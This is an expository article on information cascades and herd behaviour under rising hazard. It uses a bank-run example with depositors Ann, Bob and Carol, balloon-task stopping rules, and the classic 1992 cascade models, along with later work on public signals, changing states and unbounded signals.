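# Information cascades and herding when the probability of loss is rising

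## Staying or leaving while the danger grows: the basic ideas

A herd is a run of people who all make the same choice from some point on, for whatever reason. An information cascade is one way a herd can form. It occurs when the evidence from earlier people's choices outweighs anything a person knows privately, so the person's best choice is the same whichever way the private evidence points. Economists have modelled both since the early 1990s, usually assuming that people choose in turn while the merits of the options stay fixed. In other situations, the merits change over time. Staying in brings small gains while the chance of losing everything rises, and each person can see who else is still in. Depositors in a weak bank face this situation, as do investors in a market that most of them think is overpriced.

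Ann, Bob and Carol keep their uninsured savings in a bank that people in town have heard made bad loans. At first, all three think the bank is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each then comes across one piece of evidence. Ann, for instance, has a cousin in the loan department. They decide in turn, in full view of one another, whether to withdraw. This illustration adapts an example from *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in which Ann, Bob and Carol adopt or reject an unnamed option.

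What Ann hears from her cousin is a private signal, a piece of evidence about the true situation that only one person has. A signal can be wrong, and the signal precision p is the probability that it points to the true situation. Bob can't ask the cousin, but he sees Ann at the counter, and whatever he can infer from that is social information. The hazard is the probability that the loss happens at the next step, given that it has not happened yet. In this example, it is the chance that a bank still open today fails within the month. A stopping rule is a rule for when to leave a situation that provides a benefit for as long as one stays and the loss has not happened, such as "Withdraw in June, or sooner if the auditor resigns." The textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* adds that the decision to stop at a given step can depend only on what the person has observed by then, a condition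 that matters a good deal once other people are involved.

### How much one signal is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief that a piece of evidence warrants. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule,

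new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose signal precision is 0.7 and Ann's cousin sounds worried. The cousin would sound worried with probability 0.7 if the bank is unsound and 0.3 if it is sound, so the likelihood ratio is 7/3. Ann's odds that the bank is unsound rise from 1:1 to 7:3, a probability of 70 percent. A second, independent bad signal would raise the odds to 49:9, or about 84 percent. If the second signal were good instead, it would multiply the 7:3 odds by 3/7 and return her to even odds. When signals are equally precise, her odds therefore depend only on the number of bad signals minus the number of good ones.

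Bob's problem is harder because he has to infer Ann's signal from what she did. If he is sure that she acted on her signal, he learns as much from her withdrawal as he would from talking to the cousin. If he instead thinks there is a 20 percent chance that she needed the cash for a new roof and would have withdrawn regardless, the probability of seeing her withdraw is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76 if the bank is unsound, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 if it is sound. The likelihood ratio drops from 2.33 to 1.73, and her withdrawal raises his estimate of the chance that the bank is unsound to 63 percent instead of 70. Choices are an imperfect record of what people know, and in a cascade they carry no new evidence because people would act the same way on either signal.

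### The lone decision-maker

It helps to know what a person should do alone before considering the influence of other people. The standard laboratory version of this problem is the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, which Lejuez and colleagues introduced in 2002. A participant pumps up a balloon on a screen, and each pump adds a fixed sum to a temporary account. The participant can bank the money at any time, but loses whatever that balloon has earned if it bursts first. *Burst Beliefs* (De Groot, 2020) describes the usual version, in which the burst point is equally likely to be any of 128 pumps.

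Each pump counts as one unit. After k safe pumps, 128 − k equally likely burst points remain, so the hazard on the next pump is 1/(128 − k). The hazard is 1/128 on the first pump, 1/127 on the second, and 1 on the last. Someone who plans to stop after n pumps has a (128 − n)/128 chance of collecting n units, so the plan's expected value is n(128 − n)/128.

| Stop after | Chance of getting that far | Expected units | Hazard on the next pump |
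|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pumps | 87.5% | 14 | 0.9% |
| 32 pumps | 75% | 24 | 1.0% |
| 64 pumps | 50% | 32 | 1.6% |
| 96 pumps | 25% | 24 | 3.1% |
| 112 pumps | 12.5% | 14 | 6.3% |

The best n is 64. Someone who follows this plan ends up with nothing half the time. When it is time to stop, the next pump is still more than 98 percent safe, and it is a bad bet only because 64 units are at risk.

Looking one step ahead gives the same answer. With k units at stake, one more pump gains 1 unit with probability (127 − k)/(128 − k) and loses k units with probability 1/(128 − k). The expected change is (127 − 2k)/(128 − k), which is just above zero at k = 63 and just below it at k = 64. Looking one step ahead is enough here because once one more pump is a bad bet, every later pump is too. Stopping problems with this property are called monotone, and *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a later chapter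 of the same textbook, proves that the one-step comparison is optimal for them whenever the number of steps is finite. The comparison is not always enough in other problems, since a bad next step could lead to excellent later ones.

The rising hazard only partly explains why there is a point at which to stop in the balloon task, because the stake rises too. In general, with hazard h and k units at risk, another step that adds one unit is worth taking while (1 − h) is greater than hk. If the hazard stayed constant at 1/128, there would still be a stopping point, at 127 units. The textbook's example is a burglar who runs the same chance of capture on every job and loses all his takings if caught. He too should retire at some point, because he has more and more to lose. In the balloon task, the rising hazard brings the stopping point forward from 127 to 64.

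When the stake and the interest are fixed, only a rising hazard can make it right to stay today and wrong to stay later. Suppose a depositor has 100 units in a bank, which she loses if the bank fails, and each month the bank survives she earns 1 unit of interest and spends it. If h is the monthly hazard, she should stay while (1 − h) exceeds 100h, that is, while h is below 1/101, or about 0.99 percent. At a constant hazard of 0.5 percent she should never withdraw, and at a constant 2 percent she should never have deposited the money. But if the hazard starts at 0.5 percent and grows by 0.1 points a month, she should stay for five months, if the bank survives that long, and withdraw before the sixth, when the hazard would be 1 percent.

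All of this assumes a person who cares only about expected earnings. Someone whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the money should stop at 43 pumps, and a more cautious person should stop sooner. Real participants usually stop well short of 64. De Groot reports typical averages of 26 to 35 pumps on balloons that did not burst. Stopping at 30 has an expected value of about 23 units, about 28 percent less than stopping at 64. Part of the gap arises because these averages exclude burst balloons, which are more often the ones people meant to pump many times. When participants name their number in advance, averages rise to around 60, so tedium, or having to decide before each pump, may explain some of the rest.

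People also appear to misjudge the hazard. *Evaluating Cognitive Sequential Risk-Taking Models* (Pleskac, 2004) describes models fitted to participants' choices, which suggest that people learn from experience with the balloons but treat the chance of a burst as the same on every pump. That mistake alone would not make people too cautious. A player who believed the hazard was constant and cared only about expected earnings would stop at 30 pumps only if she thought the chance of a burst was 1 in 31, about four times the true figure on the first pump.

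### Three ways the probability of loss can rise

In the balloon task the hazard itself grows. The danger follows a schedule, and a person who knew the schedule could work out the stopping point in advance and would have nothing to learn from watching anyone else play. (Participants normally do not know it, so in practice they are learning about the hazard while it climbs.)

People can also come to think a loss is more likely when nothing has changed, because good news fails to arrive. Suppose depositors start out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that their bank is unsound. In any given month, a sound bank would publish a clean audit with probability 0.2, and an unsound bank never could. A month without a clean audit has probability 1 if the bank is unsound and 0.8 if it is sound, so each month without one multiplies the odds that the bank is unsound by 1.25. After six such months, the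 depositors' estimate of the probability that the bank is unsound has risen from 20 percent to 49 percent.

However, a bank's survival is also mild evidence that it is sound. If an unsound bank has a 10 percent chance of failing each month, the monthly multiplier falls to 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and six quiet months raise the probability that the bank is unsound to only about 34 percent. At a 20 percent failure rate the two effects cancel, and above that rate a quiet month makes the bank more likely to be sound. A long calm should therefore worry people only if a sound bank was more likely to have produced good news by now than an unsound bank was to have failed.

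Other people's departures can also raise the risk. Suppose the bank has ten depositors with 100 units each, and holds 300 units in cash and the rest in loans that it can sell quickly only at a loss. Three depositors can withdraw without harming the others. A fourth withdrawal forces the bank to sell loans at a loss, which raises the risk for those who stay, even though the loans are no worse. This increase depends on how many people have left and can happen without any news or passage of time, so even a depositor who knows the loans are good has to worry about it.

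### Three reasons other people's choices matter

Ann's withdrawal can affect Bob because he treats it as evidence about the bank, as in the arithmetic above. Ann was looking after her own savings and did not consider what Bob or Carol might learn from her. Economists call this neglected side effect an information externality. It can do harm as well as good. If Ann had left her money in because she was following somebody else, Bob would have learned nothing from her about what her cousin said.

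Her withdrawal can also change Bob's potential gain or loss directly, apart from anything it reveals. This effect is called a payoff externality. It can harm those who stay, as when withdrawals drain the cash in the ten-depositor bank, or help them, as when one boat leaves a crowded fishing ground and the remaining boats do better.

Or Bob may not want to be the odd one out. Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish two such motives, a taste for conformity and a concern for reputation, and separate both from learning. A fund manager who loses money along with everyone else may keep a job that she would lose if she had been wrong alone. Social motives can change how much risk people take even when other people provide no information and have no effect on earnings. In *Explore with Me*, Lorenz and Kray (2022) had 184 children and adolescents play the balloon task twice, once alone and once believing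 that someone their own age was watching by webcam. Participants took less risk when they thought they were being watched, even though the peer didn't exist and they saw nobody else's choices. I would not rely on the direction of that effect, since other experiments that Lorenz and Kray review found that peers made adolescents bolder or made no difference.

When people do see each other's choices, their motives are harder to separate. In *Information about peer choices shapes human risky decision-making*, Tomova and Pessoa (2018) found that participants shifted their pumping toward the choices of supposed peers, even though the experimenters had told them they could ignore this information. Either learning or conformity could explain the shift.

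In principle, we can distinguish these motives by changing one thing at a time. For example, we could show Bob that the bank's books are clean. If he was about to follow Ann only because of what she seemed to know, he will now keep his money in. If he was worried about the cash she took out, he may still be right to leave. If he was worried about looking foolish, his choice will depend on whether anyone will find out what he did. The motives also differ in how stable the resulting herd is. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a small piece of public news can overturn a cascade, whereas pressure to conform tends to hold behaviour in place.

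## Information cascades: why people stop using what they know

Two papers, written independently and published two months apart in 1992, showed how people who learn from one another's choices can all settle on the wrong option even when each of them reasons correctly.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, uses the example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people know there is a 51 percent chance that A is better. Each also has a private signal, all equally precise, and they choose in turn. Suppose 99 signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers her signal from her choice. It cancels his own, so he relies on the 51 percent and goes to A too. He would have gone there with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and faces the same decision he did. The same holds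 for everyone after them, and all hundred eat at A, although their combined signals make it practically certain that B is better.

A single choice of A is enough to start a cascade here because of the slight tilt toward A. A cascade on B would take two choices. If the first person chose B and the second had a signal for A, their signals would cancel and the tilt would lead him to choose A, so his choice would still reveal his signal.

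Banerjee's formal model has many more options, one for each point on a line. Exactly one pays, and a near miss pays nothing. Each person receives a signal with probability α. The signal is right with probability β, and a wrong signal points to a random spot. People without a signal copy someone else, which sets off the herd. Once two people have chosen the same spot, a later person whose signal points somewhere new ignores it and chooses their spot. The first of the two must have had a signal as good as hers, and the second person's choice adds a little support. Only a person whose signal matches a spot already taken can be sure, because two wrong signals have no chance of landing on the same point.

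The probability that nobody ever finds the right option, however many people take part, is (1 − α)(1 − β) ÷ (1 − α(1 − β)). If α and β are both one half, that probability is one in three. If the same people had chosen without seeing each other's choices, about a quarter of them would have found the right option.

In the model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), each person gets a signal and either adopts or rejects something. The paper's term "informational cascade" means essentially the same thing as Banerjee's "herd behavior." Banerjee stressed the harm that people who join a herd do to those behind them, while Bikhchandani and his co-authors stressed how little news it can take to reverse a herd.

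### One depositor at a time

In their later survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues reduce the 1992 set-up to what they call the simple binary model. It fits Ann, Bob and Carol's bank, which starts out equally likely to be sound or unsound, as long as the depositors' actions don't affect its soundness. Each depositor has one private signal of precision p, sees what everyone before her did but not why, and decides once whether to withdraw or stay. The right choice is to withdraw if the bank is unsound and stay if it is sound, and choosing correctly is worth the same to everyone. A depositor whose evidence is evenly balanced follows her own signal.

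If p is again 0.7 and Ann withdraws after a bad signal, Bob can infer her signal from her choice because he knows she had nothing else to go on. If his own signal is also bad, he withdraws, since two bad signals have an 84 percent chance of being right (odds of 49:9). If his signal is good, the two cancel and he follows his own, so he stays. Either way, his choice reveals his signal too.

Suppose both withdrew. Carol infers two bad signals. A good signal of her own would offset only one of them, leaving a 70 percent chance that the bank is unsound. She should withdraw whether her own signal is good or bad, so she is in a cascade.

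Dan comes next and sees three withdrawals. Carol would have withdrawn whichever signal she had, so her choice has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 49:9. Dan is therefore in the same position as Carol, and so is everyone after him. The thousandth depositor sees 999 withdrawals, which together provide only as much evidence as two signals. The public belief, meaning the probability an outsider would assign from the observed choices alone, stays at 84 percent permanently.

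If Ann and Bob had made different choices, their signals would have cancelled out. Carol would then have relied only on her own signal, as Ann did, and Dan would have been in Bob's position. So a depositor needs to know only how far one choice leads the other, not the whole history. People use their own signals while the lead is zero or one and stop when it reaches two.

Assuming only two kinds of signal simplifies the arithmetic, but cascades also form with more. In the 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that with any finite number of signal values, the probability that a cascade eventually starts approaches one as the number of people grows, provided that people who knew the truth would not be indifferent between their options. Suppose someone far down the line were still using her signal. Everyone before her would have used theirs too, so she could almost certainly infer the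 truth from their choices. Her own signal, which has limited strength, could then hardly change her mind, so she would ignore it. With more than two signal values, though, two matching choices may not be enough to start a cascade.

### How often the crowd is right

To find the chance that a cascade in the binary model is correct, we can take the depositors in pairs: Ann and Bob, then Carol and Dan, and so on. Until a cascade begins, each new pair starts from even odds. Say the bank is in fact unsound. With probability p² both members of the pair get bad signals and withdraw, which starts a correct cascade. With probability (1 − p)² both get good signals and stay, which starts a wrong one. Otherwise, with probability 2p(1 − p), they split and the next pair begins afresh. A split changes nothing about what happens later, so we can leave splits out, and the chance that the eventual cascade is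 correct is

p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²).

For p = 0.6 this is 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69. For p = 0.7 it is 0.49/0.58, or about 0.84, the same level at which the public belief stopped changing above. When p = 0.7, depositors in a cascade know that the crowd has a 16 percent chance of being wrong, and following it is still the best that any of them can do.

By the time twenty people have chosen, a cascade has almost certainly begun, even if each signal is barely better than a coin toss. The chance that a pair splits approaches one half as p falls toward 0.5, but never exceeds it. The chance that ten pairs in a row all split is therefore at most (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.098 percent.

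| Signal precision | Right when deciding alone | Right in a cascade | Right with 101 signals in view | Average number who use their signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 55% | 60% | 84% | 3.96 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 69% | 98% | 3.85 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% | 3.45 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% | 2.94 |

The fourth column is for a depositor who sees a hundred predecessors' signals as well as her own and goes with the majority. At a precision of 0.6, watching other people's choices raises her chance of being right by 9 percentage points, while seeing their signals would raise it by 38. The gap is large because, in a cascade, people's choices don't reveal most of their private information.

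### The same evidence in a different order

Suppose the first four depositors have two bad signals and two good ones between them. If the order is bad, bad, good, good, Ann and Bob withdraw, Carol and Dan withdraw despite their good signals, and so does everybody after them. If the order is good, good, bad, bad, everybody stays. In the other four orders, the first two depositors get opposite signals and so do the next two, so the fifth depositor starts from even odds. Economists call this kind of outcome path dependent because it depends on the order of events as well as the events themselves.

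The outcome changes if each depositor makes her signal public. With the order bad, bad, good, good, Carol still withdraws, since she counts two bad signals and one good one. But Dan can now see that her signal was good. With his own, he counts two of each, so he follows his own signal and stays. The fifth depositor starts from even odds because the first four signals are evenly split.

Bikhchandani and colleagues pointed out in their 1992 paper that, for any given sequence of signals, people choose identically whether they see others' signals or only their choices, until a cascade would begin. After that, a long enough run of opposing signals will change people's choices if the signals are posted on the door, but will have no effect if only choices are visible. Depositors who can read the signals also all behave alike in the long run, but because they have become nearly certain of the truth.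 Those who see only choices agree sooner and on much less evidence, so we can infer little from their agreement about how much anyone knows.

### Cascades and herds can come apart

In the binary model a cascade always produces a herd, so the two are easily confused. Someone who sees a line of people all withdraw cannot tell from that alone whether the next person would ignore a contrary signal. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, had to elicit participants' beliefs to tell cascades from herds.

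Bikhchandani and colleagues note in an earlier version of their survey that a cascade can occur without a herd when crowding lowers the payoff. For example, skippers might be choosing between a north bay and a south bay. Two boats have gone north, and the third skipper follows them whatever her own sonar shows, so she is in a cascade. But each further boat thins the catch. At some point the next skipper does better in the south, even if he agrees that most of the fish are in the north, so he goes south and the run of identical choices ends.

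The reverse case, a herd without a cascade, requires signals of many different strengths. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, showed that in some settings herds must form but cascades never do. In one of their examples, applied here to the bank, a signal is a number s between 0 and 1. All values of s are equally likely if the bank is sound. Higher values are more likely if it is unsound, and the likelihood ratio of unsound to sound is ½ + s. The best possible news, s = 0, halves the odds that the bank is unsound, so a cascade of withdrawals would require public odds of at least 2:1 that it is unsound.

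The odds never reach 2:1. By Bayes' rule, each withdrawal in an unbroken run closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so the odds go from 1 to 1.25, 1.44, 1.58 and so on, reaching about 1.94 after ten withdrawals. The eleventh depositor of a sound bank then still has a 1.4 percent chance of getting a signal good enough to make her stay. No depositor is ever in a cascade, because each would stay if her signal were good enough. But the chance of such a signal shrinks so quickly that there is about a 17 percent probability that every depositor of a sound bank, from Ann onward, withdraws.

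### Which assumptions matter

The rule for ties affects how likely a cascade is to be correct, though not whether one occurs. In the 1992 version of the model, a person with balanced evidence flips a coin. Bob might then withdraw after Ann despite a good signal, and Carol can't tell whether he did. Two withdrawals are still enough to start a cascade, but they carry less information. The chance that the cascade is correct falls from 0.69 to 0.63 at p = 0.6, and from 0.84 to 0.75 at p = 0.7. If Bob always copied Ann when his evidence was balanced, everyone would end up following Ann, and the crowd would be only as reliable as she is. Exact ties are rare in practice, but small differences in precision have the same effect. Bob would follow his own signal if it were slightly more precise than Ann's and always copy her if it were slightly less precise.

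In the binary model, depositors need to know how many people before them withdrew and how many stayed, but not the order in which they chose. People in Banerjee's model can also decide without knowing the order. It matters much more whether both kinds of choice are visible. Depositors can easily see a queue at the bank, but they can't see someone decide at home to leave her money in. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck in which people see how many others have acted, but not how many considered acting and declined, and have no direct information about their own place in the order of decisions. A cascade of inaction can't start in this model because the first person also sees that nobody has acted, so she would have to be in the cascade too, and then no one would ever act. A cascade of action becomes almost certain in a large population, whichever state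 is true. If people have some idea of how late they are in the order, a short queue suggests that many have chosen to stay, and cascades in both directions become possible again.

The model also assumes that everyone knows how everyone else decides. Dan learns nothing from Carol's withdrawal only because he knows she would have withdrawn whatever her own signal. If he took it as a sign of bad news, he would count three bad signals where there are two, and the hundredth depositor would count 99. They would still withdraw, as they would if they understood the situation, but with far too much confidence. *Learning to Unlearn* (2025) proves that, with even starting odds, a cascade begins with the third person exactly when the first two agree, whether followers are rational or naive. Common knowledge of the model therefore has less effect on whether people enter a cascade than on how confident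 they are once in it, and so on how much contrary news it would take to get them out.

The assumption that everyone has the same stakes matters more. Smith and Sørensen's 2000 paper allows for types of people who want different things from the same choice. Each type may then settle into its own herd. But learning can also stop without any herd, which they call confounded learning. People of each type keep splitting between the two options according to their private signals, but the overall mix of choices would be the same in either state of the world, so an observer can learn nothing more from it.

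With two states and a finite number of options, whether people eventually learn which option is right does not depend on their starting beliefs, as long as they rule nothing out. Chen (2026), in *Herding with Multiple States*, proves that it can with three or more states. In one example, investors decide in turn whether to buy a share that may be undervalued, fairly valued or overvalued. Buying pays if the share is undervalued, and also if it is overvalued, because investors can ride the bubble. Their signals can provide very strong evidence for either extreme but not for the middle. If they can only buy or not buy, some starting beliefs lead everyone to buy whatever the truth is. If they can also sell a small amount, they eventually learn which option is right from every starting belief. Investors who are confident that the share is overvalued now sell instead of buying, so others can distinguish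 them from investors who think it is undervalued.

Of all the assumptions, the cascade probably depends most on the one that depositors must withdraw everything or nothing. Suppose instead that they could withdraw any share of their savings, and that the loss from a mistake grew with the square of the distance from the right share, which is everything if the bank is unsound and nothing if it is sound. A depositor's best share is then the probability she assigns to the bank being unsound. At p = 0.7, Ann withdraws 70 percent after bad news and 30 percent after good news. If she withdraws 70, Bob withdraws 84 after bad news or 50 after good. If he withdraws 84, Carol withdraws 93 or 70, and Dan can infer her signal from the amount. Every withdrawal reveals a signal in this way, so no cascade forms, and depositors learn as much as they would if all the signals were public.

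A limit on withdrawals would cause cascades again. If the bank let people withdraw at most 75 percent of their savings, then after three bad signals a depositor with good news would still put the chance of trouble at 84 percent. She would withdraw the full 75 percent, as would a depositor with bad news, so observers could no longer tell them apart. People in Banerjee's model can choose from a whole line of options, but they still herd for a related reason. A near miss earns nothing, so they gain nothing by shifting their choice slightly toward their own signal.

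## What breaks a cascade, and what a rising loss does to it

In the binary model, even a herd of a thousand depositors rests on two signals, so one piece of public news can end it. Suppose Ann and Bob have withdrawn and everyone since has followed, so the public odds are 49:9 that the bank is unsound. The local newspaper then prints a reassuring report with a precision of 0.7, the same as any depositor's signal. The odds fall to 7:3. If the next depositor has also heard something good, she is back at even odds, follows her own signal and stays. If she has heard something bad, she withdraws. The cascade has ended because her choice once again depends on her own signal.

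Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade fragile if a public signal no better than one person's private signal could break it. Even after a cascade of withdrawals breaks, the depositors may go back to withdrawing. After the reassuring report, they have a 59 percent chance of ending up in a cascade of staying if the bank is sound, but only a 5 percent chance if it is unsound. The chances differ because the report mainly leads depositors to act on their private signals again, and those signals are more often right than wrong.

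Even weaker news can break a cascade under the 1992 model's coin-flip rule for ties. If people's own signals are right 70 percent of the time, two withdrawals put the odds at only about 3:1 in favor of withdrawing, so a newspaper that is right 57 percent of the time could break the cascade.

Repeated public news makes a correct cascade even more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that, with a signal precision of 0.75, the thousandth person would be in a correct cascade 81 percent of the time with no public news, 86 percent with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and 98 percent with an average of ten. If public signals keep coming, people eventually settle on the right choice.

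But public news can make people less accurate if it arrives too early. Suppose the newspaper prints a report before Ann decides, and such reports are right 71 percent of the time. Everyone will follow the report, because it is slightly more reliable than any single private signal, so everyone will also be right 71 percent of the time. Without the report, the eventual cascade would have been right 84 percent of the time. Once a cascade has begun, more public news can only help, because people's choices no longer reveal private information that the news could suppress.

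Real examples are hard to interpret. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a cascade may have started and then reversed among 84 corn growers in a New Mexico village. The share planting a new hybrid rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent in 1949, after the villagers decided it tasted worse. But villagers who had eaten the corn could judge it for themselves, so we can learn little from the reversal about how much they had relied on one another.

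### A loss that grows down the line

The following illustration uses the standard binary model, except that the loss from a mistake rises. People decide in turn whether to stay in a situation that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each has a signal that is correct with probability 0.7. Those who stay gain 1 if the situation is safe and lose L if it is dangerous, while those who leave get 0. A person should therefore stay when the odds of safety exceed L. L is 1 for the first person and grows by 2 percent with each person after that. Everyone knows the current value of L, but nobody sees how earlier choices turned out.

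A rising L can represent a rising probability of loss. Suppose a depositor earns 1 unit of interest if the bank survives the month and loses 100 units if it fails. If a sound bank never fails and an unsound one fails with probability h, L is 101h − 1. L is 1 when h is about 2 percent and 2.33 when h is 3.3 percent.

Suppose the first two people get good signals and stay. The public odds of safety are now 5.44 (49:9). A third person with a bad signal still has odds of 2.33, well above her L of 1.04, so she stays too. Everyone after her also stays, through the forty-third person. If the situation is dangerous, about 29 of the 41 people from the third to the forty-third will stay despite bad signals.

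For the forty-fourth person, L is 2.34. It has just passed 2.33, so a bad signal is now enough to make her leave, and her choice reveals her signal. What follows depends on the next few people:

- If she stays, the public odds rise to 12.7. The next person would have odds of 5.44 even with a bad signal, so the herd holds until L passes 5.44.
- If she leaves, the public odds fall to 2.33, and the next person also acts on his own signal.
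- If he leaves too, the public odds are even. Anyone with a good signal now has odds of only 2.33, which is less than L, so everyone leaves whatever their signal.
- If he stays instead, the odds return to 5.44 and the person after him faces the same choice as the forty-fourth.

The first two people tested both leave with probability 0.49 if the situation is dangerous and 0.09 if it is safe. If one leaves and the next stays, the test starts again. Including these restarts, the herd collapses with probability 0.62 if the situation is dangerous and 0.11 if it is safe. On average, the choices of about two people determine whether the herd collapses, after 41 people whose choices revealed nothing.

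If the herd survives, the pattern repeats at a higher L.

| L passes | First person tested | Public odds of safety before the test | Chance the herd survives this and earlier tests, if dangerous | Same chance, if safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 44th | 5.44 | 38% | 89% |
| 5.44 | 87th | 12.7 | 14% | 79% |
| 12.7 | 130th | 29.6 | 5% | 70% |

Steady growth in risk can therefore produce a long calm and then an abrupt reversal, with no outside shock. It would be a mistake to take the calm as evidence of safety, because the forty-third person would have stayed whichever signal she had. The reversal is also weaker evidence of danger than it looks. When everyone starts leaving, the odds of safety based on public information are even, and a person with a good signal thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the situation is safe. She leaves because the possible loss has become too large for those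 odds.

The herd also becomes more fragile as L rises, even while everyone's behaviour stays the same. When L is 1.1, a public warning would need a precision of at least 0.68 to make people with bad signals leave. At L = 2 a precision of 0.54 would be enough, and at L = 2.3 it would need to be only slightly above 0.5.

Rising losses eventually undermine any cascade of staying, but they make a cascade of leaving harder to reverse. Just after the first collapse, one good public signal of precision 0.7 would be enough to make people with good signals stay again. Once L passes 5.44, it would take two.

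The reversal is this sharp partly because the illustration has only two kinds of signal and the same L for everyone. If some people had much worse news than others, or much more to lose, a few would leave earlier. Others would learn from their departures, and the calm would be less complete.

### When the situation itself can change

In the illustration, a situation that starts out safe stays safe. If the situation can change, old evidence loses value, which can end a cascade even without news. Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith (1998), in *Social learning in a changing world*, added to the binary model the assumption that the better option switches with a fixed probability after each person's decision. During a cascade, people's choices provide no new evidence, while the chance that the old evidence is out of date keeps growing. The public belief drifts back toward even odds until a private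 signal can change someone's mind again, so every cascade ends in finite time.

Moscarini and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how long a cascade can last. With signal precision p and a switching probability e below one half, it is

log(1 − 2p(1 − p)) ÷ log(1 − 2e).

At p = 0.7, this gives about 272 people when e is 0.1 percent, 27 at 1 percent, and 5 at 5 percent. Cascades on a single option don't form if e is p(1 − p) or more, which is 21 percent here, because the world then changes too quickly for the evidence from earlier choices to outweigh a person's own signal.

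These results assume that the situation is as likely to improve as to deteriorate, but danger often only increases. Suppose a safe situation turns dangerous with probability 1 percent after each decision and never becomes safe again, while L stays at 1. After two early decisions to stay, the public belief that the situation is safe is 84 percent, and it falls by 1 percent of its current value at each step. After 19 steps it is below 70 percent, and bad signals affect decisions again. A cascade of leaving would never end in this case, because the belief that the situation is dangerous only grows over time.

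People may also switch when the right choice hasn't changed, because they think it might have. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, each private signal is right 90 percent of the time. There is a 5 percent chance that the right choice changes after the hundredth person, but the chance that the crowd switches is over 9.35 percent. A typical cascade in this example starts with a public belief of about 94 percent. Allowing for a possible change lowers it to 89.6 percent, just below the reliability of a single signal. The next few people therefore act on their own signals, which are sometimes wrong.

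### Signals strong enough to break any herd

All the signals in the rising-loss illustration had the same limited strength, so only a growing L could break the herd. Economists call signals bounded if there is a limit to how certain one signal can make a person who starts from even odds. Signals are unbounded if one can bring her arbitrarily close to certainty in either direction, however rarely. Smith and Sørensen proved that, when there are two possible situations, people almost surely settle on the right option if signals are unbounded but can settle on the wrong one if signals are bounded.

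The reason, in outline, is that if people settled on the wrong option, the public belief would have to settle too. It can't approach certainty in something false, except with vanishing probability, because a correctly calculated belief of 99.9 percent is wrong only one time in a thousand. So it would have to settle short of certainty. But at any such belief, a strong enough signal would still change a person's choice, so each choice would still reveal some information. An endless series of such choices would move the public belief, so it couldn't have settled.

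A single person can overturn a long herd. For example, suppose L stays at 1 and each signal is a number s between 0 and 1 that multiplies the odds of safety by s/(1 − s). A signal of 0.99 multiplies the odds by 99, and one of 0.01 divides them by 99. Values near 1 are more common if the situation is safe, and values near 0 if it is dangerous. In an unbroken run, each person who stays adds 2 to the public odds of safety, which rise from 1:1 to 3:1, 5:1, 7:1 and so on, reaching 201:1 after a hundred people have stayed.

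If the next person leaves, the public odds become about 2:1 in favour of danger. Everyone knows that she saw a hundred people stay and left anyway, so her own evidence must have outweighed odds of 201:1. The chance of such a departure is about 1 percent if the situation is dangerous and 1 in 41,000 if it is safe. In the binary model, by contrast, no signal could justify leaving in the middle of a cascade, so everyone would assume that a person who left had made a mistake or wanted something different.

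We can't check whether real signals are unbounded. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that no data could distinguish extremely strong signals that almost never occur from ones that never occur. They also describe a model in which wrong cascades return even with unbounded signals, because people don't know how precise others' signals are and guard against the worst case. Someone thinking of leaving the herd worries that the people in it may have been very well informed. The theorem is therefore most useful for showing that people with strong contrary evidence who are willing to act on it break a wrong herd.

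### More than two possibilities

With three or more possible situations, unbounded signals become an unreasonably strong requirement. Suppose a bank is sound, shaky or insolvent, and each depositor gets a reading of its risk with normally distributed errors. A very low reading can make a depositor almost certain that the bank is sound, and a very high one can make her almost certain that it is insolvent. But no reading can make her almost certain that it is shaky, because any reading high enough to rule out "sound" is even stronger evidence of insolvency.

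Kartik, Lee and colleagues (2024) proved in *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* that people can still learn what to do if a condition called excludability holds. For any two options, it must be possible for one person's signal to make her arbitrarily close to certain that the first is better than the second, whatever her starting belief, as long as that belief doesn't rule this out. People then eventually choose correctly whatever set of options they have. If excludability fails and the number of possible situations is finite, there is some set of options and some starting belief for which they don't. The theorem also covers people who see only some of the earlier choices, provided that latecomers don't keep relying only on the same few early ones.

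A simulation by Kartik and colleagues, translated here to the bank, shows how this works. The bank is shaky, so the right choice is to withdraw half. Depositors start out thinking there is a 35 percent chance that it is sound, 10 percent that it is shaky and 55 percent that it is insolvent. No reading could persuade the first depositor to withdraw half, so she withdraws either everything or nothing. But a later depositor can get a reading that convinces him that her choice was wrong, even if he then goes to the other extreme. After enough switching, depositors think the bank is unlikely to be either sound or insolvent, and they begin to withdraw half. To avoid getting stuck, a group needs people who can rule out a wrong choice, even if they can't identify the right one.

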